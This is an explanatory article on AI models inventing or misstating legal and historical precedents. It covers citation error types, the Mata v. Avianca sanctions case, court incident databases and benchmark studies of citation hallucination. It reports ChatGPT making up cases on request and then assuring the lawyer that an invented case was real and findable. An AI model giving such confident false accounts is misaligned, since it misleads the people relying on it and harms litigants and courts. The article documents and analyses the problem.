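# Fabricated precedents: what AI models do when users demand historical examples or case law

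## What counts as a fabricated precedent

A fabricated precedent is a nonexistent court case or historical event that a person or computer program presents as real, usually to support an argument. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, sometimes produce one when a user asks for an example. The best-known examples come from *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit in which lawyers filed decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Researchers class fabricated precedents from models as hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported content that a model states as fact. The word "fabricated" does not imply an intention to deceive.

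A user arguing about consumer law might write, "No court has ever held a manufacturer liable to someone it had no contract with. Name one time this happened." The model can name a real case, *Donoghue v Stevenson*, in which a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposing snail in it. Britain's highest court ruled in 1932 that the maker could be liable to her without a contract. The model can also name this case but misdescribe it, for instance as a ruling that manufacturers must pay even when they have taken every care. It can invent a case, such as "Harcourt v Penrose Dairies (1951)". Or it can answer that there is no such case, which would be false here, so a negative answer is not automatically honest.

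### Precedents and counterexamples

In ordinary speech, a precedent is any earlier case or event offered to support or refute a claim about a present one. Lawyers use the word only for an earlier court decision, and they give it more force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that courts in common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, treat an earlier decision as part of the law. This means a lower court must follow a higher court's ruling when the facts are the same in the relevant respects, even if its judges think the ruling was a mistake. A lawyer who cites a made-up decision is therefore in effect misstating the law.

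Only a judgment's holding, the point of law that the court actually decided, is binding. Most cases create no precedent, because the two sides agree about the law and dispute only what happened. So a real decision may be useless as authority (a court decision, statute or rule that a legal argument relies on). Holdings can also be hard to state. The ginger beer case might set a rule about drinks, about anything people consume, or about any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless, and a lawyer has to read the whole judgment to choose. Whether someone has misdescribed a real case is therefore sometimes a matter of opinion.

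Lawyers can try to distinguish an unwelcome precedent by reading the judgment, finding a relevant difference in the facts and asking the court not to follow it. If the case is invented, there is no judgment to read, and they spend the time looking for it instead.

A historical event, such as a strike or treaty, is evidence that something similar can happen, or of what tended to follow when it did. It does not bind anyone as a legal precedent can, and its weight depends on how closely the past situation matches the present one.

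A single counterexample refutes the claim "no A has ever been B" without any such weighing, however old or untypical it may be. This makes "name one time" an effective demand and an invented reply unusually damaging, because a user who believes the reply will give up a claim that may well be true. If the claim concerns only a tendency, such as "sanctions usually fail", one invented case among ten real ones does much less harm. Exposing the invention removes the supposed counterexample but does not prove the general claim.

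### How a language model produces a citation

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) explains the mechanism to judges in England and Wales. A large language model learns from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word, or part of a word. A public chatbot builds its answer from the words the model predicts to be most likely, not from an authoritative database, so the answer is not necessarily the most accurate one.

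Legal citations suit this process well because they follow a rigid form. In *Who Checks the Citations*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) explain the parts of one example, *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The parties' names come first, followed by the volume (997), the reporter, which is the series of books that prints the decisions (F.2d, the second series of the Federal Reporter), and the page on which the decision begins (762). The second page number (767), which American lawyers call a pincite, marks the relevant passage. The brackets contain the court, here the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, and the year.

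A model sees many case citations during training, so it learns their format: two surnames, a number, an abbreviation and another number. It can learn that volume 997, page 762 belongs to *Aves* only from documents that cite *Aves*, and an obscure case may have very few of those. A model that has not learned the specific link can still fill each place with something likely, and the usual training methods give it some incentive to do so because they favour a guess over an admission of ignorance. The result looks as complete as a real citation. A reader who knows the reporters well might notice an impossible volume number, but most readers would have to look the case up.

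All this describes closed-book answering, in which the model relies only on what it learned in training. With retrieval, a search program finds documents and gives them to the model before it answers. A model that has been given the judgment has less need to guess at names and numbers, but it can still misstate the holding or credit a legal standard to the wrong source. *When Citations Mislead* (2026) uses the term "intrinsic hallucination" for such errors, which a model makes despite having the authoritative text.

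### Five kinds of citation error

That kind of error produces a misrepresented precedent, a real case or event cited for something it does not show. Several smaller faults fall between outright invention and misrepresentation. Liu and colleagues sorted them into five types, based on errors found in US court filings.

The clearest kind of fabricated precedent is a citation to a case that does not exist. In *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, a federal case in Nevada, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited the non-existent "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". Another kind is the mismatched case name, where the name and the reference lead to different cases. An attorney in *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive* cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* as 2019 WL 1396975. In the commercial database Westlaw, that number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*.

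A wrong page number sends the reader to a page of the right case that does not support the point. Liu and colleagues made their own example by changing "830 F.3d at 514" to "830 F.3d at 511". An altered quotation puts words in quotation marks that the decision does not contain. The plaintiff in *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive Software* misquoted *Chambers v. NASCO*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision, as describing courts' power "to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct". The last type is misrepresented content. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a defamation case, the defendant's attorney cited a real Pennsylvania decision, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for the rule that a plaintiff must show the exact defamatory words and their source, but *Blackwell* does not address that question.

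These types differ a good deal in seriousness, and one citation can combine several. A wrong page number is often just carelessness, and people make this mistake without AI. The automated checker that Liu and colleagues built found more than ten human typing errors in briefs from before 2022. An altered quotation may keep its meaning, as when someone replaces a word with a synonym. A mismatched name is harder to classify. Liu and colleagues give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", where the volume and page are real but contain *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* If a decision with the cited name and holding exists elsewhere, the precedent is real and only the volume or page is wrong; otherwise, the precedent is fabricated. A checker has to search by name as well as by number to tell which.

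A citation can also mislead even if it passes all five checks. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, imagine a user who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. An answer of "yes" can cite a real rule, Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), which sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. But the next subparagraph gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that an authority must exist, support the claim, apply in the right jurisdiction, be current, and have the legal status that the answer gives it. A judge's dissent fails the last condition if the answer presents it as the ruling. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a set of tests for legal AI systems, includes a similar fault, using a local regulation to override a higher-ranking statute. All of these are misrepresented precedents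 or authorities in the sense above, and checking only whether the source is real will not catch them.

The five types do not all apply equally well to history. Invention carries over directly. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which runs heavily used research archives, warns in its *Important notice* that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even platforms. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* names two nonexistent sources, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository. The counterpart of a mismatched case name is a real event with the wrong date or participants, or a real catalogue number attached to another document. Some fabrications combine invented and real details. WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026)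 describes a made-up article attributed to a real researcher and a real journal. Wrong page numbers and altered quotations also occur in references to books and speeches. Misrepresented content is harder to identify in history than in law because no court has ruled on what a particular strike or treaty proves, and historians may disagree about it in good faith.

### Three honest negative answers

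Producing a case proves that it exists, but proving that a case does not exist is harder. In *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, the psychologist Mazor (2025) illustrates why with a shopper looking for durian, a fruit with a very strong smell. The shopper smells nothing and concludes that the shop has none. This conclusion is sound only if the shopper would have smelled a durian had there been one, so the shopper sniffs a mandarin to check that their nose is working. Memory works the same way. People can safely conclude "I have never met this person" only if they can add "and I would not forget that face". *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002) reports a similar general test from the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, which holds that arguing from a lack of evidence is reasonable when evidence would have come to light if the claim were true.

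How much an empty search lowers the chance that a suitable case exists depends on how likely the search was to find one. If *p* is the chance, before any search, that a suitable case exists, and *s* is the chance that the search would find it if it did, then the chance that the case exists after an empty search is *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*). To illustrate with invented numbers, if *p* is 50 per cent and *s* is 90 per cent, about a 9 per cent chance remains. If *s* is only 30 per cent, about a 41 per cent chance remains. The chance falls to zero only if the search was certain to find any suitable case that existed.

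Some registers come close to that ideal. *LexAgentHallu* gives the example of an answer that cites Article 1300 of China's Civil Code, which has only 1,260 articles, so the cited article cannot exist. US case law has no comparable complete list. CourtListener, a large free database of court opinions, has gaps, and Liu and colleagues found that weaker models wrongly treated a case's absence from it as proof that the citation was invented. Checking is easier in Canada, where a single free public database, CanLII, is close to complete for decisions since 2001.

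Historical examples are usually harder to check than either, because people lose records or never make them. Pliny the Younger, for example, described the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 in detail without mentioning the destruction of Pompeii. A published article should appear in its journal's contents list, but a letter may lie in one box in one archive, and Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano that it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". The same difficulty affects definitions of fabrication. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a scholarly reference as hallucinated when no authoritative source can be found that matches its title, authors, identifier, venue and year. This rule is workable, but it can misclassify a real reference if the search misses the source.

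A model that has no case to offer can therefore truthfully say one of three things, each of which needs different evidence. A statement of ignorance ("I do not know of one") needs no search because it concerns only what the model can recall. It neither proves nor refutes the user's general claim.

A model should say "I searched these sources and found none" only if it actually searched, and it should name the sources so that someone else can repeat the search. A closed-book model cannot truthfully give this answer because it cannot search. Emilia Marcyk, a librarian at Michigan State University, gave WKAR a good example of how a person might report an empty search. She said she cannot prove that a reference is fake, but she can tell a reader "here's where I'd expect to find it, and I'm not seeing it".

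A claim that no such case exists needs a search that would have found the case, in a record complete enough to contain it. A claim that an event never happened also needs a reason to think that someone would have recorded it. American evidence law makes the same distinction. Under Rule 803(10), in the US Courts' *Amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, a witness may testify that a "diligent search" found no public record, as proof that the record does not exist. Such testimony may be used to prove that an event did not happen only if a public office regularly kept records of events of that kind.

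Researchers often group these answers as abstention, which covers any reply that declines to name a case, including a flat refusal. The differences matter to users, and a flat refusal is rarely the best option. Taranukhin and Shwartz want a system to narrow its answer to what the authorities support, ask for missing facts, or correct a false premise (an untrue assumption built into the question). For example, "Which court held that employers may read private letters?" assumes that some court did. A model that finds only a ruling about office email can offer that ruling, explain how it differs, and add that it found nothing on letters.

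## Reported incidents in courts and public documents

Most well-documented fabricated precedents are recorded in court rulings, because judges have to decide what to do about the people who file them. The most informative ruling is still the first famous one, Judge Castel's 2023 sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca*. The lawyer responsible gave the court his ChatGPT conversation history, so Castel could describe both what the lawyer typed and what he filed.

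### The requests in *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. The airline asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had missed the two-year deadline for suing under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to reply that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period. American law halts most lawsuits against a company once it files for bankruptcy, but Schwartz needed a decision holding that this halt also paused the Convention's deadline.

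Schwartz had practised only in state courts, and his firm had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the two main American legal databases. It used Fastcase, which gave it limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

In his first request, he told ChatGPT to argue that a defendant's bankruptcy tolls the time limit under the Convention, but he did not ask for a case. ChatGPT described the treaty, time limits and the bankruptcy rule in general terms, said the answer depended on the law of the country where the passenger sued, and then asserted that bankruptcy does toll the period. It cited no decisions. Castel pointed out that the remark about national law was doubtful, because courts have generally read the Convention as intended to set a uniform time limit.

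Schwartz then typed "provide case law in support" of the same proposition, and later "show me specific holdings in federal cases" where an airline's bankruptcy had tolled the period. He also typed "show me more cases" and asked for some in which the Convention had allowed tolling. Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up".

Schwartz worded all these later requests as if such decisions existed, and in the ones Castel quotes he never asked whether any court had rejected the argument. ChatGPT offered no cases while Schwartz was asking for an argument and began inventing them when he asked for authority. One conversation is not enough to establish that the wording caused the inventions, because nobody asked the same model a neutral question for comparison.

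Avianca's lawyers replied on 15 March 2023 that they could not find most of the decisions, and that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. They added that he had cited no "existing authority" for the idea that bankruptcy law tolls the two-year period. They did not claim that no court had ever accepted the argument, and Castel did not decide whether one had. *Mata* therefore leaves open whether ChatGPT had missed a real precedent or none existed.

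### Inside "Varghese"

Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies of the decisions. On 25 April they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written, six of them from decisions the lawyers later admitted did not exist. Castel examined "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" most closely. It was supposedly a 2019 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, printed at 925 F.3d 1339.

Many of its details were real but belonged elsewhere. The docket number was that of *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*. The volume and page led to *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different appeals court. The three judges named were real. Two sat on the Eleventh Circuit, and the third, Patrick Higginbotham, sat on the Fifth. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) noted in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that Higginbotham sometimes sits on the Eleventh Circuit as a visitor, so a reader who checked only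 the names could reasonably have accepted the panel.

The text itself also showed signs of fabrication. It opens with Susan Varghese suing over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then switches to a plaintiff named Anish Varghese, whom the airline had kept off an overbooked flight from Bangkok. He files for one type of bankruptcy and later appears in another without explanation. The airline also goes bankrupt, in China, and the text breaks off before any conclusion. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". The Eleventh Circuit's clerk confirmed that nobody named Varghese had been a party there since the court's electronic records began in 2010.

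"Varghese" also cited other cases, some of which were invented too. "Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp." does not exist, and its volume and page belong to *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*. "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines" shares its name with a 1996 Supreme Court case about which damages relatives could recover under an older air treaty, but ChatGPT presented it as a 2008 Eleventh Circuit decision relevant to bankruptcy. Other citations had the correct name, volume and page but misrepresented what the case said. *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, for example, is a real Supreme Court decision, but it does not contain the words "Varghese" quoted from it. Someone who spot-checked the citations might have found a real one and become more confident in the rest.

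The shorter fabricated decisions had similar faults. "Petersen v. Iran Air" conflated the District of Columbia with Washington state and cited itself as precedent. "Miller v. United Airlines" applied an international treaty to a real 1991 crash on a domestic flight, and relied on a 1992 bankruptcy for which Castel found no public record.

### How the lawyers checked, and what it cost them

Schwartz searched for "Varghese" but could not find it. He told the court he had thought the decision might be unpublished, under appeal, or hard to obtain. "I just never thought it could be made up," he said. But "Varghese" had a Federal Reporter citation, and Schwartz knew of free websites where he could enter such a citation and read the decision. That kind of search would almost certainly find a real case, so an empty result would be strong evidence that the case did not exist. Failing to find an unpublished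 ruling in a limited database would have meant little.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and whether the other cases were fake. It answered that "Varghese" existed and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis. The answer came from the same system that had invented the case, so it was not an independent check. Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. In his May affidavit, he implied that ChatGPT had reassured him before a filing. In June, he swore that he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the cases were fake.

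Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filings. LoDuca read the first one for style but did not look up any of the cases it cited.

Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty between them and to write to Mata and every judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. He penalized the lawyers for acting in bad faith, chiefly by standing by the cases after neither the airline nor the court could find them. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem in March.

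Castel appended "Varghese" to his order with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the full text into their databases anyway and added links from its citations. Within days they replaced the text with an image. The damage seems to have ended there. By June 2026, the only other court to have cited "Varghese" was Elrod's, which used it as an example of the danger.

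### Counting the incidents

The standard source for counts of these incidents is a public database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began in April 2025. It includes rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-hallucinated material, and some in which the court suspected AI use but did not confirm it. It excludes fake citations that no court connected with AI.

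It has grown quickly. In December 2025 it had 712 entries, with five or six added each day (Ochsner, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). On 19 October 2026 it had 2,203, of which 1,264 dated from 2026 (Demir, 2026, *Commit or Abstain?*). The latest figure is 2,334, on 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

Some of these matters involve no invented cases. By Demir's count, someone cited a real authority for something it does not support in 933 of the 2,203 matters, or 42 per cent. Many entries contain several kinds of error, so the share involving fabricated precedents is not simply the remaining 58 per cent. Elrod wrote in February 2026 that the problem is now often false quotations and false statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than an invented case.

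The rise appears to have stopped. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The pace in December 2025 was five or six a day, or roughly 500 a quarter, so the number of new cases probably peaked around the turn of the year. Elrod's remark in February that things were getting worse fitted the figures available then.

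It is harder to say how much has changed. A ruling can come months after the offending brief (almost four in *Mata*), and Charlotin adds rulings as he learns of them, so the most recent totals may still grow. He attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, but Liu and colleagues found no consistent decline in invented citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models. Lawyers may instead be checking more, or judges may have tired of writing about the subject, and the quarterly totals can't show which explanation is right.

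Even within the United States, counts differ by source. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library found 1,058 American cases in Charlotin's database, while Lexis had attached warnings about unverifiable citations to 889 rulings and Westlaw to 797. Most of the difference between Charlotin and Westlaw is in state courts, where Charlotin had about 340 cases and Westlaw had 152.

### Who files them

People without lawyers account for most recorded incidents. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries in Charlotin's database on 12 October 2026 and found 885 from self-represented litigants and 587 involving lawyers. Matthew Lee, an English barrister, keeps a separate collection of British cases. He knew of only two or three in February 2025, but *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that the collection has reached 100. For Canada,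 *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) reports 111 published decisions from January 2024 to 10 March 2026 that flagged invented cases.

| Country | Recorded incidents | Self-represented | Lawyers | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,492 | 59% | 39% | Vaquill AI |
| United Kingdom | 100 | 64% | 18% | Lee |
| Canada | 111 | 78% | not given | Macintosh Zheng |

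These lists use different definitions. Lee includes suspected and disputed incidents, and warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI. Another 18 per cent of his entries are mixed or unclear, for instance because an adviser drafted a document for someone who had no lawyer. Macintosh Zheng counts only decisions that flag non-existent cases, whatever their source. In 82 of the 111 decisions, the court found or presumed that AI had produced the cases, and in the other 29 it did not settle whether AI had.

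The Canadian survey is unusual in counting the invented cases as well as the decisions that mention them. Macintosh Zheng found at least 211 invented cases across 42 courts and tribunals. The true figure is probably higher, because in 54 of the decisions the judge mentioned invented citations without identifying them. The number of decisions rose from seven in 2024 to 80 in 2025, with 24 more in the first ten weeks of 2026.

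Most of the lawyers involved work alone or in small firms. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the firms in 114 American cases from Charlotin's database that involved lawyers or paralegals and dated from June 2023 to early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public offices, half were solo practices, 40 per cent were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, and two were firms of more than 1,000. The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 56 per cent of the cases and the defendant in 31 per cent.

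Pfefferkorn points to heavy workloads and limited support in small offices. *Mata* is consistent with this, since Schwartz's firm had no subscription to either main database. But her figures describe the lawyers whom courts caught, and she does not compare them with small firms' share of all court filings. The figures therefore do not show that a lawyer in a small firm is more likely to file an invented case than one in a large firm. The same caution applies to litigants without lawyers, and Lee states it about his own percentages. An inexperienced litigant may also be easier to catch.

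Most incidents end without a fine. In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, Langham (2026) counted 524 American entries for 2025, with monetary sanctions in 97 and referrals to disciplinary bodies in 59. For 2026, up to 27 July, she counted 668 entries, with 58 monetary sanctions and 21 referrals. The share of entries with a monetary sanction fell from 19 to 9 per cent, though some of the 2026 matters may have been waiting for a final decision. Langham still takes her counts as a sign that judges are losing patience. Vaquill AI found a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204 among American entries that involve lawyers and record a sum of money. These sums include opponents' legal fees as well as penalties.

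### Appeal courts in 2026

Two rulings by federal appeals courts in early 2026 show how the errors have changed since *Mata* and how judges try to trace them. In *Fletcher*, decided in February, Elrod's court identified 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in a single reply brief. The brief attributed 15 quotations to real court decisions and one to an opponent's brief. Several were dull and plausible, such as one stating only that due process requires notice and a hearing before a court imposes sanctions. The misstatements were easier to catch for anyone who opened the cases. For example, the brief cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as reversing a sanctions award that the decision had affirmed.

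The lawyer first said she had relied on publicly available versions of the decisions. Elrod and her colleagues checked the case summaries on the free sites she named and found none of the false quotations. When they asked directly about AI, she said she had used it only to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs. The judges concluded instead that AI had drafted much or all of the brief and that she had not checked it, and they fined her $2,500.

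*Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026) involved two Tennessee lawyers who had filed appeals over a dispute at a 2022 fireworks show. The court found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in their briefs, not counting possible typing errors. It ordered the lawyers to supply copies of every case they cited, state whether they had used AI, and explain how they had checked their citations. They refused and called the order void, partly because a clerk had signed it. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that the court fined each lawyer $15,000 and ordered them to pay their opponents' legal fees for the appeal and double costs.

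LawNext also points out that the court never expressly found that AI had produced the citations. Without the lawyers' cooperation, the court had no direct evidence of this, and Bush held that the source of the citations made no difference because a lawyer must read every case he cites. That reasoning is enough for a sanction, but it means that a prominent "AI hallucination" ruling may contain no proof that a model was involved.

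The older type of error still occurs. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* reports that a brief to the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit contained seven cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer admitted this when the court asked.

### Judges, government lawyers and a consultancy

Invented cases have also appeared in judges' own work. Charlotin's entry for *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, heard in the High Court of Andhra Pradesh, India, in January 2026, lists a judge as the user of AI and records four fabricated decisions, but does not identify the tool. Langham counted four American incidents involving judges in 2025 and four more by late July 2026. These incidents matter more than their small number suggests because readers of a judgment expect the court to have already checked the cases it cites, whereas an opposing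 lawyer has every reason to look up the cases in a brief.

Government lawyers have made the same mistakes. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Judge Numbers found that a federal government lawyer had knowingly submitted a brief with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings that came from his use of generative AI. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior Crown prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. Two judges called the explanation for the error "unsatisfactory". The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, so lawyers may pick up invented cases without using a chatbot.

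Far fewer incidents are documented outside court. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, 2026) covered one example, a publication about AI by the consultancy KPMG. It also reported a warning from GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, that hallucinated citations were becoming more common. A consultancy's report has no opposing side with a motive to look up every source, and nobody has to write a public ruling when a source is false. Such incidents come to light only when a journalist, a rival or a company like GPTZero checks the sources.

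### What the incident counts leave out

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, a company that sells software to lawyers, estimates the rate of incidents by comparing about 955 American incidents with the roughly 40 million cases filed in the United States since January 2023. That comes to one incident per 41,000 cases, or about 0.002 per cent. Charlotin likewise told Robert, "I don’t think there are that many cases, all things considered."

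The ratio is a sound measure of how often courts report the problem, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how often models invent cases. For an incident to be counted, someone must use AI in a case, the AI must produce a false citation, the user must miss it, and a court must both notice it and write about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people use AI in 10 per cent of cases, that it produces a false citation in 5 per cent of those, that users miss 20 per cent of the false citations, and that courts report 2 per cent of the ones users miss. Courts would then report a false citation in 0.002 per cent of all cases. The result would be the same if AI produced false citations at a fiftieth of that rate, in 0.1 per cent of the cases where people use it, but users missed 40 per cent of them and courts reported half of those.

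Nobody knows how many incidents have occurred. Clio says the true number is almost certainly higher than the documented one, and Macintosh Zheng describes his Canadian total as a minimum with an unknown upper limit. Courts also differ in how readily they write about false citations, and some judges simply disregard them. Many rulings never reach the databases that researchers search.

The rulings rarely identify the model, let alone its version. Pfefferkorn found a named tool in only 34 of her 114 cases, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. Vaquill AI found a named tool in 117 of 587 American entries involving lawyers. ChatGPT was again the most common, though several dozen of the 117 named products sold specifically to lawyers. ChatGPT may appear most often only because so many people use it.

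The prompt is usually missing too, and that gap matters most for explaining why models invent cases. In *Whiting*, Bush repeated a suggestion from earlier American rulings that AI is more likely to hallucinate when little or no authority exists for what the user wants, as when a lawyer asks for a citation for a principle that has no support. Schwartz's conversation fits this suggestion. Testing it on the other incidents would require knowing what each person asked for and whether a suitable real case existed, and the rulings seldom record either.

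## Experiments that ask models for case law

Court rulings can't show how often models invent cases, so researchers have tried to measure it by prompting models and checking their answers. The published error rates range from almost zero to almost 100 per cent. Models have changed a lot since the first experiments, but much of the spread comes from what the researchers asked for and what they counted as an error.

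### Questions about real cases

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic experiment. They drew 5,000 real decisions from each level of the US federal courts and sent more than 800,000 questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. Some of the 14 kinds of question required only a basic fact, such as which court decided the case or who wrote the majority opinion. Harder ones required a quotation, an authority the opinion cites, or the central holding.

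Dahl and colleagues had the right answers on file for nine of the 14 kinds of question, but not for the other five, which included the central holding. They asked the model each question of these five kinds twice, with settings that let its answers vary, and used GPT-4 to look for contradictions between the two replies. If the replies contradict each other, at least one is wrong. The method misses wrong answers that the model repeats, so it gives only a minimum error rate.

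On the questions with known answers, the error rate ranged from 58 per cent for GPT-4 to 88 per cent for Llama 2. On questions about a case's central holding, it was at least 63 per cent. The questions named real cases, so a wrong answer usually misdescribed a case, for instance by crediting the opinion to the wrong judge, and these rates don't measure how often models fabricate precedents. The cases were also a random sample, and most federal decisions are obscure.

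The patterns are more useful today than the percentages. All the models made more mistakes about district court decisions than about Supreme Court ones. Three of the four models were much more accurate on roughly the top tenth of Supreme Court decisions, ranked by prominence based on how other decisions cite them. One would expect this if a model learns about a case from the documents that mention it.

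Dahl and colleagues also compared the models' confidence with their accuracy. All four were overconfident. GPT-4 was the most accurate, but its confidence matched its accuracy less closely than GPT-3.5's or PaLM 2's did. The models also often accepted false premises in questions. They did best when asked whether a real case existed, partly because they tended to answer "yes" about any case. Schwartz asked ChatGPT the same kind of question about "Varghese."

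### Eight generations of ChatGPT

Lawyers and litigants often ask a chatbot for a whole document, which leaves the chatbot to choose which cases to cite. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of request on eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each once the default for free ChatGPT users. They collected court filings containing AI-invented citations and worked backwards to prompts that could have produced those filings. One of the 92 prompts is a request for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a woman pay court fees. It includes the instruction to "cite relevant cases", followed by facts about her joint bank account, home and lawsuit.

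Liu and colleagues looked up the more than 8,000 case citations that the models produced in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reporter reference did not match. GPT-3.5 hallucinated about 25 per cent of its citations, and the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 hallucinated 1.23 per cent. The rate for GPT-5.1, from late 2025, was 6.57 per cent, a statistically significant increase over GPT-4o (*p* = 0.001). The count left out real cases cited for points those cases do not support, so the full share of bad citations was probably higher.

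A court document can contain many citations, so the chance that it includes a hallucinated one can be much higher than the rate per citation. If errors were independent, a brief with 15 citations would have about a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation at GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57 per cent, and about a 17 per cent chance at GPT-4o's rate. In practice errors may cluster in certain documents, which would lower both figures. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so the risk per document can grow even when the rate per citation does not.

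The newer models also relied less on landmark cases. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited more than 500 times elsewhere, compared with 105 for the GPT-4o release that ranged most widely. Dahl and colleagues' results suggest that models should make more errors with less famous cases, but the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and had the lowest error rates. Obscurity alone therefore does not explain why GPT-5.1 did worse.

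All 92 prompts come from filings in which an AI tool had already gone wrong, so they may be harder than average, and 6.57 per cent may overstate GPT-5.1's rate in routine drafting. The comparison between models is more reliable because every model received the same prompts. Demir cites it as evidence that the problem is not diminishing with newer models. That is a fair reading of the trend up to late 2025, but the experiment has no later data.

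### Recovering the cases a court relied on

Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, set a much harder task. They took 1,000 real US opinions from the past decade, turned each into questions that a lawyer might ask, and used the cases cited in the opinion as the answer key. In one example, a New Jersey lawyer asks which precedents to cite for a client who was a passenger in a car that police searched without a warrant. The key contains at least 13 citations, including 392 U.S. 1, the reference for *Terry v. Ohio*, the Supreme Court's 1968 decision on stopping and frisking suspects.

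The 21 models had to answer closed-book, usually in no more than 400 tokens (about 300 English words). If a model gives *m* citations, the answer key has *n*, and *k* match, the score out of 100 is 200*k* / (*m* + *n*). Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first both on the main task, with 6.80, and on a variant that supplied a few of the citations and asked for the rest, with 6.35. Size helped only a little. On the main task, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 3.82 and the 8-billion version scored 1.47. SaulLM-54B, a model trained specifically on legal text, scored 3.77.

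These scores understate the models' ability. A good lawyer who answered the New Jersey question with five sound precedents could also score badly, because the court might have cited others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their keys are not the only legally relevant answers. The matching rule is also strict. The key for a New Hampshire question includes 135 S. Ct. 1609, and a model that cited the same decision as 575 U.S. 348 would get no credit. A score below 7 is good evidence that models cannot reconstruct a court's list of authorities from memory, but much weaker evidence that they cannot name a real and relevant case.

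Chen and colleagues found that the models scored far higher when judging a citation than when generating one, and concluded that verifying citations is easier. Scores for judging citations ranged from 41 to 76 for spotting an altered volume, page or reporter, and from 67 to 96 for deciding whether a named case was the right authority.

That may well be true, but the marking exaggerates the gap. In the error-spotting task, a model earns two points out of five for wrongly reporting an error in a correct citation, and the same for noticing a real error but failing to correct it. A model that always reported an error and never supplied the right citation would therefore score 40 out of 100. Of the 21 models, 16 scored between 41 and 48.

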